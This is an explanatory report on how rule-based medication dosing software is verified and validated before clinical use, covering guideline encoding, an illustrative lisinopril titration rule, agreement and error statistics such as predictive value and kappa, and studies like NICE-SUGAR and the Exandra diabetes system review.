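# Validating rule-based software that advises on medication doses before clinical use

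## How rule-based medication advice works and what makes it right

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. A rule-based system works from if-then statements written by people, not from patterns learned from data. For medication, the software checks a patient's prescriptions and test results against its rules and advises starting or stopping a drug, or raising or lowering its dose. The clinician then decides what to do.

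Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks (2019), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trace software that advises on medication to the 1960s, when early programs helped pharmacists check for allergies, duplicate drugs and drug interactions. They call decision trees, which follow steps of if-then-else logic, the oldest models and still the most used in practice. Marshall (2026), in *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*, writes that decision support is increasingly part of the digital systems of Britain's National Health Service.

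Rule-based software can give wrong advice even when it has no programming errors, because the guideline behind a rule may be flawed or the patient data may be out of date. The rules therefore need testing, even though anyone can read them.

### From guideline to code

*Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes a system for opioid prescribing with three parts: patient data from the electronic record, a knowledge base containing the encoded guideline, and a program that evaluates the data against the knowledge base and produces advice for that patient.

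Rule-based medication software can work from few inputs. *A Computable Algorithm for Medication Optimization in Heart Failure* (Dorsch, Sifuentes and colleagues, 2023) tests a University of Michigan algorithm that uses the name and daily dose of each drug, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, potassium, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), allergies and intolerances, race, and a symptom grade. One example patient takes low doses of a beta-blocker and of lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor (a drug that lowers blood pressure and eases the heart's work). If blood pressure, heart rate and blood results are normal, the algorithm advises raising both doses and starting a third drug, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. Another patient already takes all three types of drug, with the beta-blocker and ACE inhibitor at high doses. For this patient, the algorithm advises only a switch to a newer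 combination, sacubitril/valsartan.

The Michigan group built the algorithm by turning the text of the American heart failure guideline into a decision tree for each class of drug. Heart failure doctors and cardiology pharmacists checked the trees. The group then coded them and ran the code on synthetic patients before using real data.

Converting a guideline's prose into a decision tree is difficult because guidelines leave gaps that a human reader can fill but a computer cannot. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks give the example of diarrhoea, where someone must decide whether watery stool is enough or whether it must also occur more than three times a day. Sometimes the guideline itself has no single answer. In *Analytical validation of Exandra*, Grechuta, Shokouh and colleagues (2025) found such cases while encoding the Diabetes Canada guideline for type 2 diabetes, and resolved them using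 the opinion of specialists appointed by Diabetes Canada.

Rules can also conflict. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks point out that an order for the antidepressant nortriptyline can trigger three alerts, each with different advice, if the patient has failing liver and kidneys and, for genetic reasons, breaks the drug down slowly. Exandra's designers handled conflicts by arranging the rules in layers. Main rules generate the drug recommendations, safety rules modify them for interactions and contraindications, and master rules can override the rest.

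### An invented rule and an invented patient

The rule below is an illustration, not a guide to treatment. It covers titrating lisinopril in heart failure, which means changing the dose in steps towards a target. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The program works through the lines in order and stops at the first one that applies.

1. If the potassium or creatinine result is missing or more than 14 days old, keep the dose and request a blood test.
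2. If potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L, halve the dose.
3. If the daily dose is below 20 mg, systolic blood pressure is at least 110 mm Hg, potassium is 5.0 mmol/L or lower and creatinine is 2.5 mg/dL or lower, double the dose, up to 20 mg.
4. In any other case, keep the dose.

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman takes 5 mg a day. Her systolic pressure is 124, her creatinine is 1.1 and her potassium is 4.6. Both blood results are six days old. Line 3 of the rule applies, so the advice is 10 mg. The table changes only her potassium result and shows what would happen if line 1 had been left out by mistake.

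| Potassium in the record | Advice from the full rule | Advice without line 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6, six days old | Raise to 10 mg | Raise to 10 mg |
| 4.6, 90 days old | Keep 5 mg, request a test | Raise to 10 mg |
| No result | Keep 5 mg, request a test | Depends on how the program treats a blank |
| 5.8, today | Halve to 2.5 mg | Halve to 2.5 mg |

The two bottom rows may describe the same woman on the same day, before and after a blood test. A program that stores the blank potassium value as zero would mistakenly count her potassium as low enough and double the dose.

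Such faults are common in working systems. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues (2023) followed 4,564 alerts over 22 months at a hospital in Lille. About a fifth did not actually meet the conditions of the rule that triggered them, because data arrived late or not at all; some concerned drugs that the doctor had already stopped. The Lille software had no access to vital signs, nor to drug doses before October 2020, so the lisinopril rule above could not have run there. In the Michigan test, the algorithm advised starting an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug at 95 visits where the patient already took one, because the trial's records listed it only as "other".

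### Calculators, alerts and titration advice

Medication software gives advice at different points in prescribing. Once the clinician has chosen a drug, a dose calculator works out how much to give, such as an insulin rate for the current blood glucose or a smaller dose for a patient with poor kidney function. An alert responds to a prescription the clinician has already written. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks call this critiquing, and *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* presents a method for turning guidelines into rules of that form, "if conditions then criticize". Software can also advise starting or titrating a drug without a new prescription to trigger the advice. For example, the Michigan algorithm checks each drug class and lists any that are missing or dosed too low.

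Products mix these functions, but the difference matters for testing. A rule triggered by an order produces nothing when nobody orders anything, and most rules seem to work this way. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks cite an analysis of one large collection in which a new order triggered 94% of the rules. Alerts can also fail to account for context. An order for the heart drug digoxin may start treatment, or it may only change the hour at which a patient takes it. Advice to check potassium makes sense when treatment starts but is a nuisance when only the hour changes. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks report that systems in the Netherlands still have difficulty distinguishing such orders.

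### Four meanings of "right"

Suppose the software advises 10 mg of lisinopril. People might call that advice right because it follows the written rule, follows the guideline, matches what competent clinicians would do, or leaves the patient better off. They often don't say which they mean, and advice can meet one of these standards but fail another.

When a guideline changes, rules written from the earlier version no longer match it. The version of the Michigan algorithm that Dorsch and colleagues tested had no rules for SGLT2 inhibitors, a drug class prominent in the newer heart failure guideline, so its advice could follow every rule and still omit a recommended drug. Ali, Greer and colleagues (2026), in *Association of an Algorithm‐Generated Medication Optimization Score With Clinical Outcomes*, used a later version of the algorithm that includes the class.

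Clinicians' judgement can differ from both. In Lille, 3,612 alerts met the conditions of their rule. Pharmacists thought 1,070 of these worth raising with a doctor, and doctors accepted 699 of the resulting suggestions. The most frequent non-urgent alert advised replacing one anticoagulant, enoxaparin, with another, tinzaparin. Surgical wards always refused this advice because they frequently reconsider whether a patient needs an anticoagulant at all, so whether advice is useful may depend on the ward. However, a refusal does not prove that the advice was wrong, and Robert and colleagues usually did not know why doctors had refused.

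Blood glucose control in intensive care shows that advice can follow its rules, agree with guidelines and satisfy clinicians, yet still do harm. In 2001, a trial in Leuven found fewer deaths among mainly surgical patients when staff used insulin to hold glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL (summarised in Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*). Later trials gave conflicting results, but many professional organisations recommended tight control. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports a subsequent trial that randomly assigned 6,104 adults to a tight target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a looser one of 180 mg/dL or less. Treatment algorithms on a secure website guided insulin dosing in both groups.

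A nurse who raised the insulin as the tight-control algorithm directed was following the written rule. The algorithm's blood glucose target matched professional recommendations and the practice of clinicians who had adopted them, though some clinicians rarely used tight control. But within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, against 24.9% of the other group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

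Both groups had algorithms from the same website and differed in their glucose target, so these results don't point to a software fault. It is still uncertain why the tight target did harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) lists low glucose, the insulin itself and episodes of severe hypoglycaemia as possible causes. The rest of the patient's care may matter too. In a later trial, *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, patients did not receive early feeding through a vein, and tight control changed neither deaths nor the time they needed intensive care. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (2024), Honarmand and colleagues prefer insulin titration with an explicit decision support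 tool but advise against intensive targets. Checking the software's advice against the recommendations of the time would not have exposed the problem with the target.

### Verification, validation and the order of tests

Verification checks that the software follows its written rules, while validation checks that the advice is right for its intended patients and use. Verification can catch a programmer's error, such as typing 6.5 where the lisinopril rule has 5.5. But if the panel that wrote the rule put 6.5 in it, the code passes verification and only validation can reveal the danger.

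Authors use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks, as well as Grechuta and colleagues, use "technical validation" for work that is largely verification. For Exandra, this work included automated tests on every new build. The team also kept a set of cases and compared each build's recommendations with the earlier ones, so that no advice changed without medical review. *The development and implementation of a guideline-based clinical decision support system* describes an antibiotic system whose developers checked the data it extracted against the patient record. They also checked its advice against both their flowcharts and the local guidelines, which is partly validation.

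*From assistant to collaborator*, a review of software for kidney failure, covers ten studies of rule-based systems. Five of the studies had no formal validation protocol, and only one tested its system rigorously at outside centres.

Developers who test thoroughly tend to begin with what is cheap and harmless and move towards real patients:

1. verification of the code against the written rules;
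2. expert review of test cases, which are real or invented patient descriptions;
3. comparison with several clinicians who judge the same cases;
4. retrospective replay, in which the rules run on past records;
5. simulation, in which the advice acts on modelled patients;
6. silent running on live patient data, while treating clinicians do not see the advice;
7. trials in which clinicians do see it;
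8. monitoring after installation, including reports of malfunctions.

Few systems go through all eight, and the order varies. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks first test a new rule on historical records. At least 90% of its alerts, and at least 95% of the cases where it gives no alert, must be correct before an expert panel considers whether the alerts are useful. They then test the rule on a live record, and after that with a small group of users. If they change the rule at the live stage, they restart the tests from the beginning. Every rule they installed still needed unforeseen adjustments later.

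Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a system will pass another. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains why for learned models, and the same reasoning applies to written rules. Testing on records from another hospital shows whether the system works on new patients. Running it silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, shows whether the data arrive in time and whether the number of alerts is bearable. Only a study in which clinicians see the output can show whether it changes care.

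### Harmful doses and missed increases

If software raises lisinopril in a woman whose potassium is already 5.8, the harm may come within days, and someone may well trace it to the dose. Leaving a patient on 5 mg for two years when she could tolerate 20 mg can also harm her, but no particular event reveals the mistake. Dorsch and colleagues cite the ATLAS trial, which compared 32.5 to 35 mg of lisinopril a day with 2.5 to 5 mg in patients with heart failure. The high dose did not significantly reduce deaths, but it cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 24%. Missed increases therefore put some patients in hospital, though nobody can identify those patients afterwards.

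Human prescribers often make this error. Schuuring, Treskes and colleagues (2024), in *Digital solutions to optimize guideline-directed medical therapy prescription rates*, describe substantial "prescribing inertia" in heart failure and attribute it to short staffing, limited time and worry about side effects, among other causes. Gautam, GC and colleagues (2026), in *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*, report that insufficient dose increases are still common. Rule sets can focus far more on overdosing than on underdosing. Of the 89 rules in use at Lille by April 2021, 27 dealt with overdosing and one with underdosing. That balance may suit a pharmacy safety service, but good results there would be little evidence that software can find patients whose dose is too low.

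Guarding against one error can also produce more of the other. Software that never advises an increase never causes an overdose by raising a dose, but reviewers who look only at the advice it gives won't see the increases it missed. Suppose the lisinopril rule required a systolic pressure of 130 instead of 110 before advising an increase. Fewer patients would end up with dangerously low blood pressure, but more would stay on a dose that is too small, including the invented woman, whose pressure is 124.

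## How agreement and error are calculated

Reviewers can count the dose increases the software missed only if someone has judged every patient's dose, including those of patients for whom the software advised nothing. That judgement is the reference standard, and it may come from an expert panel, a guideline or the patient's later results. In the invented example below, a program reviews 200 patients taking lisinopril, and 60 of them need a different dose.

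| | Change needed | No change needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises a change | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Software advises no change | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The usual measures divide these counts in different ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Correct advice to change ÷ all advice to change | 40/50 = 80% |
| Sensitivity | Correct advice to change ÷ all patients needing a change | 40/60 = 67% |
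| Specificity | Correct advice not to change ÷ all patients needing no change | 130/140 = 93% |
| Percentage agreement | All cases where software and reference standard match ÷ all cases | 170/200 = 85% |

A developer who reported only that 80% of this program's advice to change a dose is right would be accurate, but would leave out that the program missed a third of the patients who needed a change. Researchers who examine only the 50 cases in which the program advised a change can calculate the positive predictive value but none of the other measures. A table like this also may not show the direction of a change. If a patient needs less lisinopril and the program advises more, the patient is still counted in the top left cell unless the researchers count only changes in the right direction.

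All these figures depend on the reference standard. The positive predictive value of the Lille alerts could be 79%, 23% or 15%, depending on whether the written rules, the pharmacists or the doctors set the standard. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*, which covers a 20-rule tool for hospital pharmacists, uses the share of alerts that led a pharmacist to intervene (90 of 447). Sensitivity also depends on the standard. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, define it as the share of patients with an adverse drug event for whom an alert had appeared, so failing to flag a wrong dose that did no harm would not count as a miss.

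In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. The guidance covers tests with a yes-or-no result, including tests for a condition that should prompt a change of treatment. If researchers compare a test with any other method, the FDA wants them to call the same fractions positive and negative percent agreement, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. By that standard, comparing the software's advice with one doctor's prescriptions measures agreement, not accuracy.

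The FDA also warns against rechecking only the disagreements. Suppose software and a clinician agree on 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reviews only the other 20 and finds the software right in ten. Counting all 80 agreements as correct puts the software's accuracy at 90%, but if the software and the clinician were both wrong in eight of them, the true figure is 82%.

### Rare errors and false alarms

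Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a program checks prescriptions that doctors have written. It flags 95% of those with an error (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the rest (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 prescriptions.

| Prescriptions with an error | Errors flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
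| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

The program recognises errors equally well in all three rows, but the bottom row has 980 sound prescriptions, and a tenth of them set off false alarms. A positive predictive value from a test set in which half the cases are errors is therefore a poor guide to a ward where one prescription in 50 is wrong.

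Carli and colleagues report an extreme example, a hospital alert for a dangerous fall in platelets caused by the drug heparin. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 87%, but its positive predictive value was 2.3%. The formula above implies that fewer than four in 1,000 cases were real. Most positive predictive values in their review were between 20% and 40%.

Designers can raise an alert's positive predictive value by making its trigger stricter. In one study in the review, the value was 36% for an alert based on a single low laboratory result and 83% for one that required a fall of at least half between two results. A stricter trigger may reduce sensitivity, since patients whose results fall more slowly no longer trigger the alert.

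Sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients are in the study, although they do not change arithmetically with frequency. The lisinopril rule will easily handle a potassium of 4.2 or 6.5, but mistakes are more likely when the result is close to a cut-off, out of date or missing. The FDA notes that studies that leave out difficult cases make a test look better than it will be in use.

### Agreement beyond chance

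When most patients need no change, two methods that nearly always give the answer "no change" will usually agree, even if neither takes any account of the patient. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example of 200 patients, the program advises a change for 25% and the reference standard indicates a change for 30%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on a change in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of patients and on no change in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, a total of 60%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

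Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all the dogs. When Kowalska, Holz and colleagues changed the data so that about half the agreed verdicts were failures, agreement was still 53 out of 60, but kappa rose to 0.77.

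The low value was still a useful warning, since the vets had agreed on only one dog that should not breed. But a reader who saw only kappa could not tell whether the vets disagreed often or failures were rare. The FDA discourages using either kappa or overall percentage agreement on its own. Scales that turn kappa into words don't help much either. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and their kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others.

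Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa suits ordered categories, such as a large cut, a small cut, no change and an increase, because it penalises distant answers more than neighbouring ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance ÷ average distance expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to how many categories apart the two answers are. Quadratic weights square that number, so large disagreements count for much more. Authors need to state which weights they used.

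### A worked example: 1,656 insulin adjustments

*A novel method for measuring patients' adherence to insulin dosing guidelines* (Toussi, Choleau and colleagues, 2008) studied 28 teenagers with type 1 diabetes at a French summer camp. The teenagers adjusted their own insulin four times a day using a two-page guideline. The researchers coded the guideline as a program and compared its adjustments with the patients'. The program was the reference against which the patients were tested, but kappa is the same whichever of the two is the reference.

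In the table, −1 means a cut of up to one unit of insulin, and −2 means a cut of between one and two units. Plus signs mark increases of the same sizes.

| Patient's adjustment | Program: below −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Above +2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 31 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 61 |
| −2 | 1 | 8 | 37 | 69 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 131 |
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 75 | 143 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 248 |
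| 0 | 3 | 49 | 125 | 609 | 49 | 18 | 0 | 853 |
| +1 | 0 | 4 | 49 | 101 | 46 | 5 | 0 | 205 |
| +2 | 0 | 6 | 23 | 51 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 111 |
| Above +2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Total | 4 | 74 | 326 | 1,032 | 188 | 32 | 0 | 1,656 |

Toussi and colleagues write that the guideline never allowed a change of more than two units, but the first column of counts includes four cuts by the program that were larger than that. The cause may be a fault in the code or in how the changes were sorted into categories.

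The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the exact matches. They total 740, or 45%, which is the published figure. The direction and kappa figures below are this report's own calculations from the published table.

- Same direction: both sides cut the dose in 141 pairs, left it alone in 609 and raised it in 97. That makes 847 pairs, or 51%.
- Opposite directions: the patient raised the dose when the program cut it in 86 pairs, and did the reverse in 56. That makes 142 pairs, or 8.6%.
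- Kappa: multiplying each category's row total by its column total, adding the products and dividing by 1,656² gives a chance agreement of 0.369. Kappa is (0.447 − 0.369) ÷ (1 − 0.369), or 0.12.
- Weighted kappa: the two sides were 0.90 categories apart on average, against 1.00 for random pairing of the same choices. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 0.10, and quadratic weights give 0.09.

Toussi and colleagues report "extreme disagreement" in 2% of pairs. They define it as adjustments in opposite directions, but their count of 26 matches only the pairs at least four categories apart. By that definition, extreme disagreement was about five times as common as they report.

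Sensitivity also depends on whether changes in the wrong direction are counted. The program called for a change in 624 pairs, and patients made some change in 380 of these, or 61%. But 142 of those changes were in the wrong direction, and excluding them lowers the figure to 38%.

A method that ignored the patient and always left the dose unchanged would have matched the program exactly in 62% of pairs, compared with 45% for the patients, though its kappa would be zero. If neighbouring categories also count as agreement, this method reaches 93% and the patients reach 75%. A wide tolerance can therefore make even useless advice look accurate when most correct changes are small.

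Counting neighbouring categories as agreement can also change a ranking. For bedtime glargine, a long-acting insulin, 70% of pairs matched exactly, compared with 33% for the fast-acting insulin before dinner. When neighbouring categories were included, agreement was slightly higher for the dinner dose, at 78% compared with 76% for glargine.

None of this shows whether the patients or the program chose better doses. Physicians supervised the teenagers on most days, and Toussi and colleagues acknowledge that the guideline had shortcomings, which a later version addressed.

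### Errors in the size of a dose

If software advises an exact dose, researchers can measure how far it is from the reference dose. Three measures are common:

- mean error = the sum of (advised dose − reference dose) ÷ number of cases
- mean absolute error = the same sum with every minus sign dropped ÷ number of cases
- share within a margin = cases in which the difference is no more than, say, 20% of the reference dose ÷ all cases

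Suppose two patients each need 35 mg of warfarin a week, and the software advises 25 mg for one and 45 mg for the other. The mean error is zero because the overdose cancels the underdose, but the mean absolute error is 10 mg and neither dose is within 20% of the dose needed. Mean error can show whether software tends to advise doses that are too high or too low, but not whether individual doses are right.

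Asiimwe, Blockman and colleagues (2021), in *Stable warfarin dose prediction in sub‐Saharan African patients*, tested a formula that predicts the weekly warfarin dose from age, weight, HIV status and the target range for blood clotting. The formula comes from a statistical fit to earlier patients rather than written rules, but the same measures apply. They compared its predictions for 270 patients with each patient's stable dose, meaning one that had kept clotting in range at two visits in a row. On average the formula's doses were only 3.8% too high, a difference that chance could explain. But the mean absolute error was 12.6 mg a week, when the typical patient took 35 mg, and only 43% of the doses were within 20% of the stable dose.

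The researchers also tested a fixed dose of 35 mg a week for everyone. It had a mean absolute error of 11.9 mg and was within the margin for 50% of patients. The formula did no better, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The fixed dose would have put more patients at risk of a serious underdose (20%, against 16% for the formula) and fewer at risk of a serious overdose (11%, against 14%).

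The 20% margin is a convention. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* justifies it on the grounds that a larger change in warfarin dose may matter clinically. Other drugs need their own margins, which researchers should set before they see the results.

### No dangerous advice in 300 cases

If experts review 300 independent cases and find no dangerous advice, the true rate of dangerous advice could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 safe cases in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut for samples of more than 30 cases. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. A two-sided 95% interval, which many papers use, would reach 1.2% for 300 cases. In a hospital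 where software advises on 100 doses a day, a 1% rate means about one dangerous recommendation a day. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error.

The cases must also give the software a chance to make the error. If only 12 of the 300 patients have high potassium, the study has tested the lisinopril rule's most important safeguard only 12 times. Such small numbers leave wide confidence intervals. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that missed none of 12 anticoagulant errors at a Seoul hospital, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity began at 73.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the reliability of a report of zero harm depends on the search for harm, and recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers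 looked.

The 3 ÷ n shortcut assumes independent cases, but repeated visits by one patient are not independent. A woman whose kidneys work poorly in March will probably have the same problem in April, and a rule-based program gives the same advice whenever the inputs are the same. Her second visit therefore adds less information than a new patient would. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when members of a group are very alike, the effective sample size shrinks towards the number of groups, which here is the number of patients.

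*Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* uses a standard approximation for repeat admissions, which leads to this formula:

effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the average number of cases per patient and r is the correlation between cases from the same patient, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the 300 cases come from 30 patients with ten visits each and r is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 81 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the limit is about 10%.

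In the camp study, repeated measurements from the same patients had a small effect on one result and a more serious effect on another. Toussi and colleagues treated all 1,656 pairs as independent and calculated a margin of 2.3 percentage points around their 45%. Using the 28 patients' individual rates instead widens the margin to about 3.5 points, which hardly changes the interpretation. Counts of rare events are more sensitive to individual patients. One teenager accounted for about five of the 26 extreme disagreements, so leaving that patient out would have cut the count by almost a fifth.

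### Weighting errors by likely harm

Weighted kappa accounts for how far apart two answers are, but not for how the difference would affect the patient. Doubling lisinopril when potassium is 5.8 mmol/L is far more dangerous than wrongly keeping the dose unchanged for another two weeks. Clinicians have to supply the information about how each error would affect the patient.

In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, two consultant physicians, three pharmacists and two nurses scored each medication error from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). Errors with an average score below 3 were classed as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. The panel also scored 15 errors with known outcomes to check its judgement.

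Severity-weighted scores can distinguish programs with the same accuracy. Suppose two programs each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The first program's errors all score 1, so its total is 50. The second makes 45 errors that score 1 and five that score 9, so its total is 90. A third program with 90 errors that each score 1 would also total 90, but few clinicians would consider it as dangerous as the second. Researchers should therefore report the number of severe errors separately from any weighted total.

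An error grid similarly grades measurement errors by clinical risk. For *The hypoglycaemia error grid*, specialists rated the risk from hypothetical differences between a continuous glucose monitor and a fingerprick test, from none to severe, and the researchers averaged the ratings for every combination of the two readings. In *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, Martha Lyon describes a grid that sorts differences between glucose readings by the size of the insulin dosing error they would cause. A hospital can adapt this grid to its own insulin protocol. A grid for dosing software could put the advised dose on one axis and the reference dose on the other, with separate risk zones for overdoses and underdoses.

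### What a study must report

The FDA's advice on diagnostic tests covers much of what readers need in order to interpret an accuracy figure for dosing software. Guidelines for agreement studies, and a recent standard for research on medical error, add further items. A study should report:

- the reference standard, including who made the judgements, whether they worked independently and whether they had seen the software's advice;
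- how the researchers chose the cases, because, as *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns, picking only high-quality cases or those from unusual practices biases the result;
- how many cases needed a change or contained an error, and how that compares with the setting where clinicians will use the software;
- the full table of counts, with increases and decreases kept apart;
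- each percentage as a fraction too, such as 490/500 beside 98.0%, with a 95% interval;
- the number of patients as well as the number of decisions, and how the intervals allow for repeated visits;
- every case left out of the analysis, and every case in which the software gave no clear answer, such as a request for a new potassium test;
- the margin for a correct dose and the definition of a dangerous error, both fixed in advance, with the number of dangerous errors in each direction;
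- the score of a simple alternative, such as a fixed dose or no change;
- how the researchers settled on the sample size, which *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* asks them to explain.

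## Expert review of test cases

Developers of dosing software usually ask experts to judge its advice on a set of test cases before clinical use. The percentage of advice that the experts accept depends heavily on how the developers chose the cases and what they did when an expert objected.

### Where test cases come from

Developers can write test cases by hand. *A Mobile App for Hypertension Management Based on Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes seven such scenarios, which together produced every possible judgement in the app's decision tree at least once. Three nurses with doctorates then wrote their own recommendations for comparison with the app's.

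A handwritten case can put a patient exactly on a cut-off. For example, an invented rule halves the lisinopril dose when potassium is above 5.5. If a programmer coded this as "5.5 or above", only a test patient with a potassium of exactly 5.5 would expose the mistake. But people who write both the rules and the cases tend to overlook the same situations in both.

A computer can instead draw each value at random, within limits that keep the patient medically plausible. This produces combinations nobody would have thought of, but it can miss cut-offs. If potassium varies evenly from 3.0 to 7.0 in steps of 0.1, on average one case in 41 has a value of exactly 5.5, and a set of 100 cases has about an 8% chance of containing none. Someone must also work out the right answer to each generated case. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, which covers software for managing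 several symptoms at once, reports running hundreds of generated cases with answers fixed in advance, and comparing hundreds of results by hand with flowcharts that an expert clinician had approved.

Test cases drawn from patient records have realistic combinations of illnesses and realistic gaps in the data. However, dangerous situations are rare in these records, so a small sample may contain none.

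Each of these methods tests only a small part of what complex software can do. *Test Case Selection in Pre-Deployment Testing of Complex Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a test of ATHENA, a hypertension system from the Veterans Affairs hospital in Palo Alto and Stanford University. ATHENA's rules had 26 decision points and 3,120 possible combinations of output. The 100 test cases covered every major pathway but only 1% of the combinations.

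Reviewers can find errors that test cases miss by reading the rules in another form. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes ASTI, a critiquing system whose finished version passed all 2,392 test cases used during development. Its designers also converted most of the rule sets into decision trees that listed every treatment the software would allow for each type of patient. Reviewing the trees helped them find errors in the rules.

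### Automated tests between versions

A change to one rule can break advice that used to be right. Goldstein (2008) warned in *Evaluating Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a seminar on ATHENA, that software updates are particularly error-prone. She recommended keeping a set of cases with known correct answers and running them before each new version goes into use. Programmers call this regression testing, and Exandra's developers automated it for every build.

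The stored answers need upkeep because a new guideline can make an old answer wrong. Automated tests detect only differences from the stored answer, so if that answer was wrong from the start, the tests will pass the error and flag any correction.

*Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes automated tests at a Dallas medical centre. Its example is an alert that prompts emergency nurses to check that a patient with a suspected stroke can swallow before giving oral medication. The team wrote tables of the alert's intended settings before anyone built it. Every test failed at first, as expected. During building, one test showed that a dismissed alert would stay silent for 2 hours instead of the intended 24, which would have given busy nurses too many repeat alerts. The centre's full set of 6,126 checks runs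 in under three minutes.

Such tests are a form of verification, and here they missed a gap in the specification. The original rule checked for scheduled oral drugs, but emergency staff often order drugs "as needed". The team found the gap only when they ran the alert silently on live patients.

### The Exandra study

Exandra, the type 2 diabetes system that follows the Diabetes Canada guideline, has "chapters" on blood glucose, blood lipids, blood pressure and antiplatelet drugs, which make clots less likely. Grechuta and colleagues tested it in two stages. In the first, two of the developer's own medical experts independently checked 950 randomly generated cases against the guideline. They reviewed the same cases again after each repair until they found no errors.

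The second stage used 1,000 new cases and 18 outside reviewers. In 950 cases the reviewers saw Exandra's real advice. In the other 50, the researchers had altered the advice to contradict the guideline, to find out how often reviewers would accept incorrect advice. The reviewers did not know which cases these were. Each reviewer worked within one chapter and was asked whether the advice was consistent with the guideline, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the possible answers.

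They accepted 556 of the 950 genuine cases, or 58.5%. They rejected 259 and were unsure about 135.

The researchers then showed the reviewers a live demonstration of the full product and interviewed them about their "no" and "not sure" answers. Reviewers changed 228 of the rejections and 110 of the unsure answers to "yes". That left 894 accepted cases, 42 rejected, 10 unsure and 4 with no final answer. Grechuta and colleagues report a precision (positive predictive value) of 95.5%, which is 894 divided by the 936 cases that ended as "yes" or "no".

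| Chapter | Accepted at first | Accepted after interviews | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 151/282 (53.5%) | 263/278 | 94.6% |
| Blood lipids | 179/282 (63.5%) | 276/281 | 98.2% |
| Blood pressure | 144/282 (51.1%) | 267/276 | 96.7% |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 82/104 (78.8%) | 88/101 | 87.1% |
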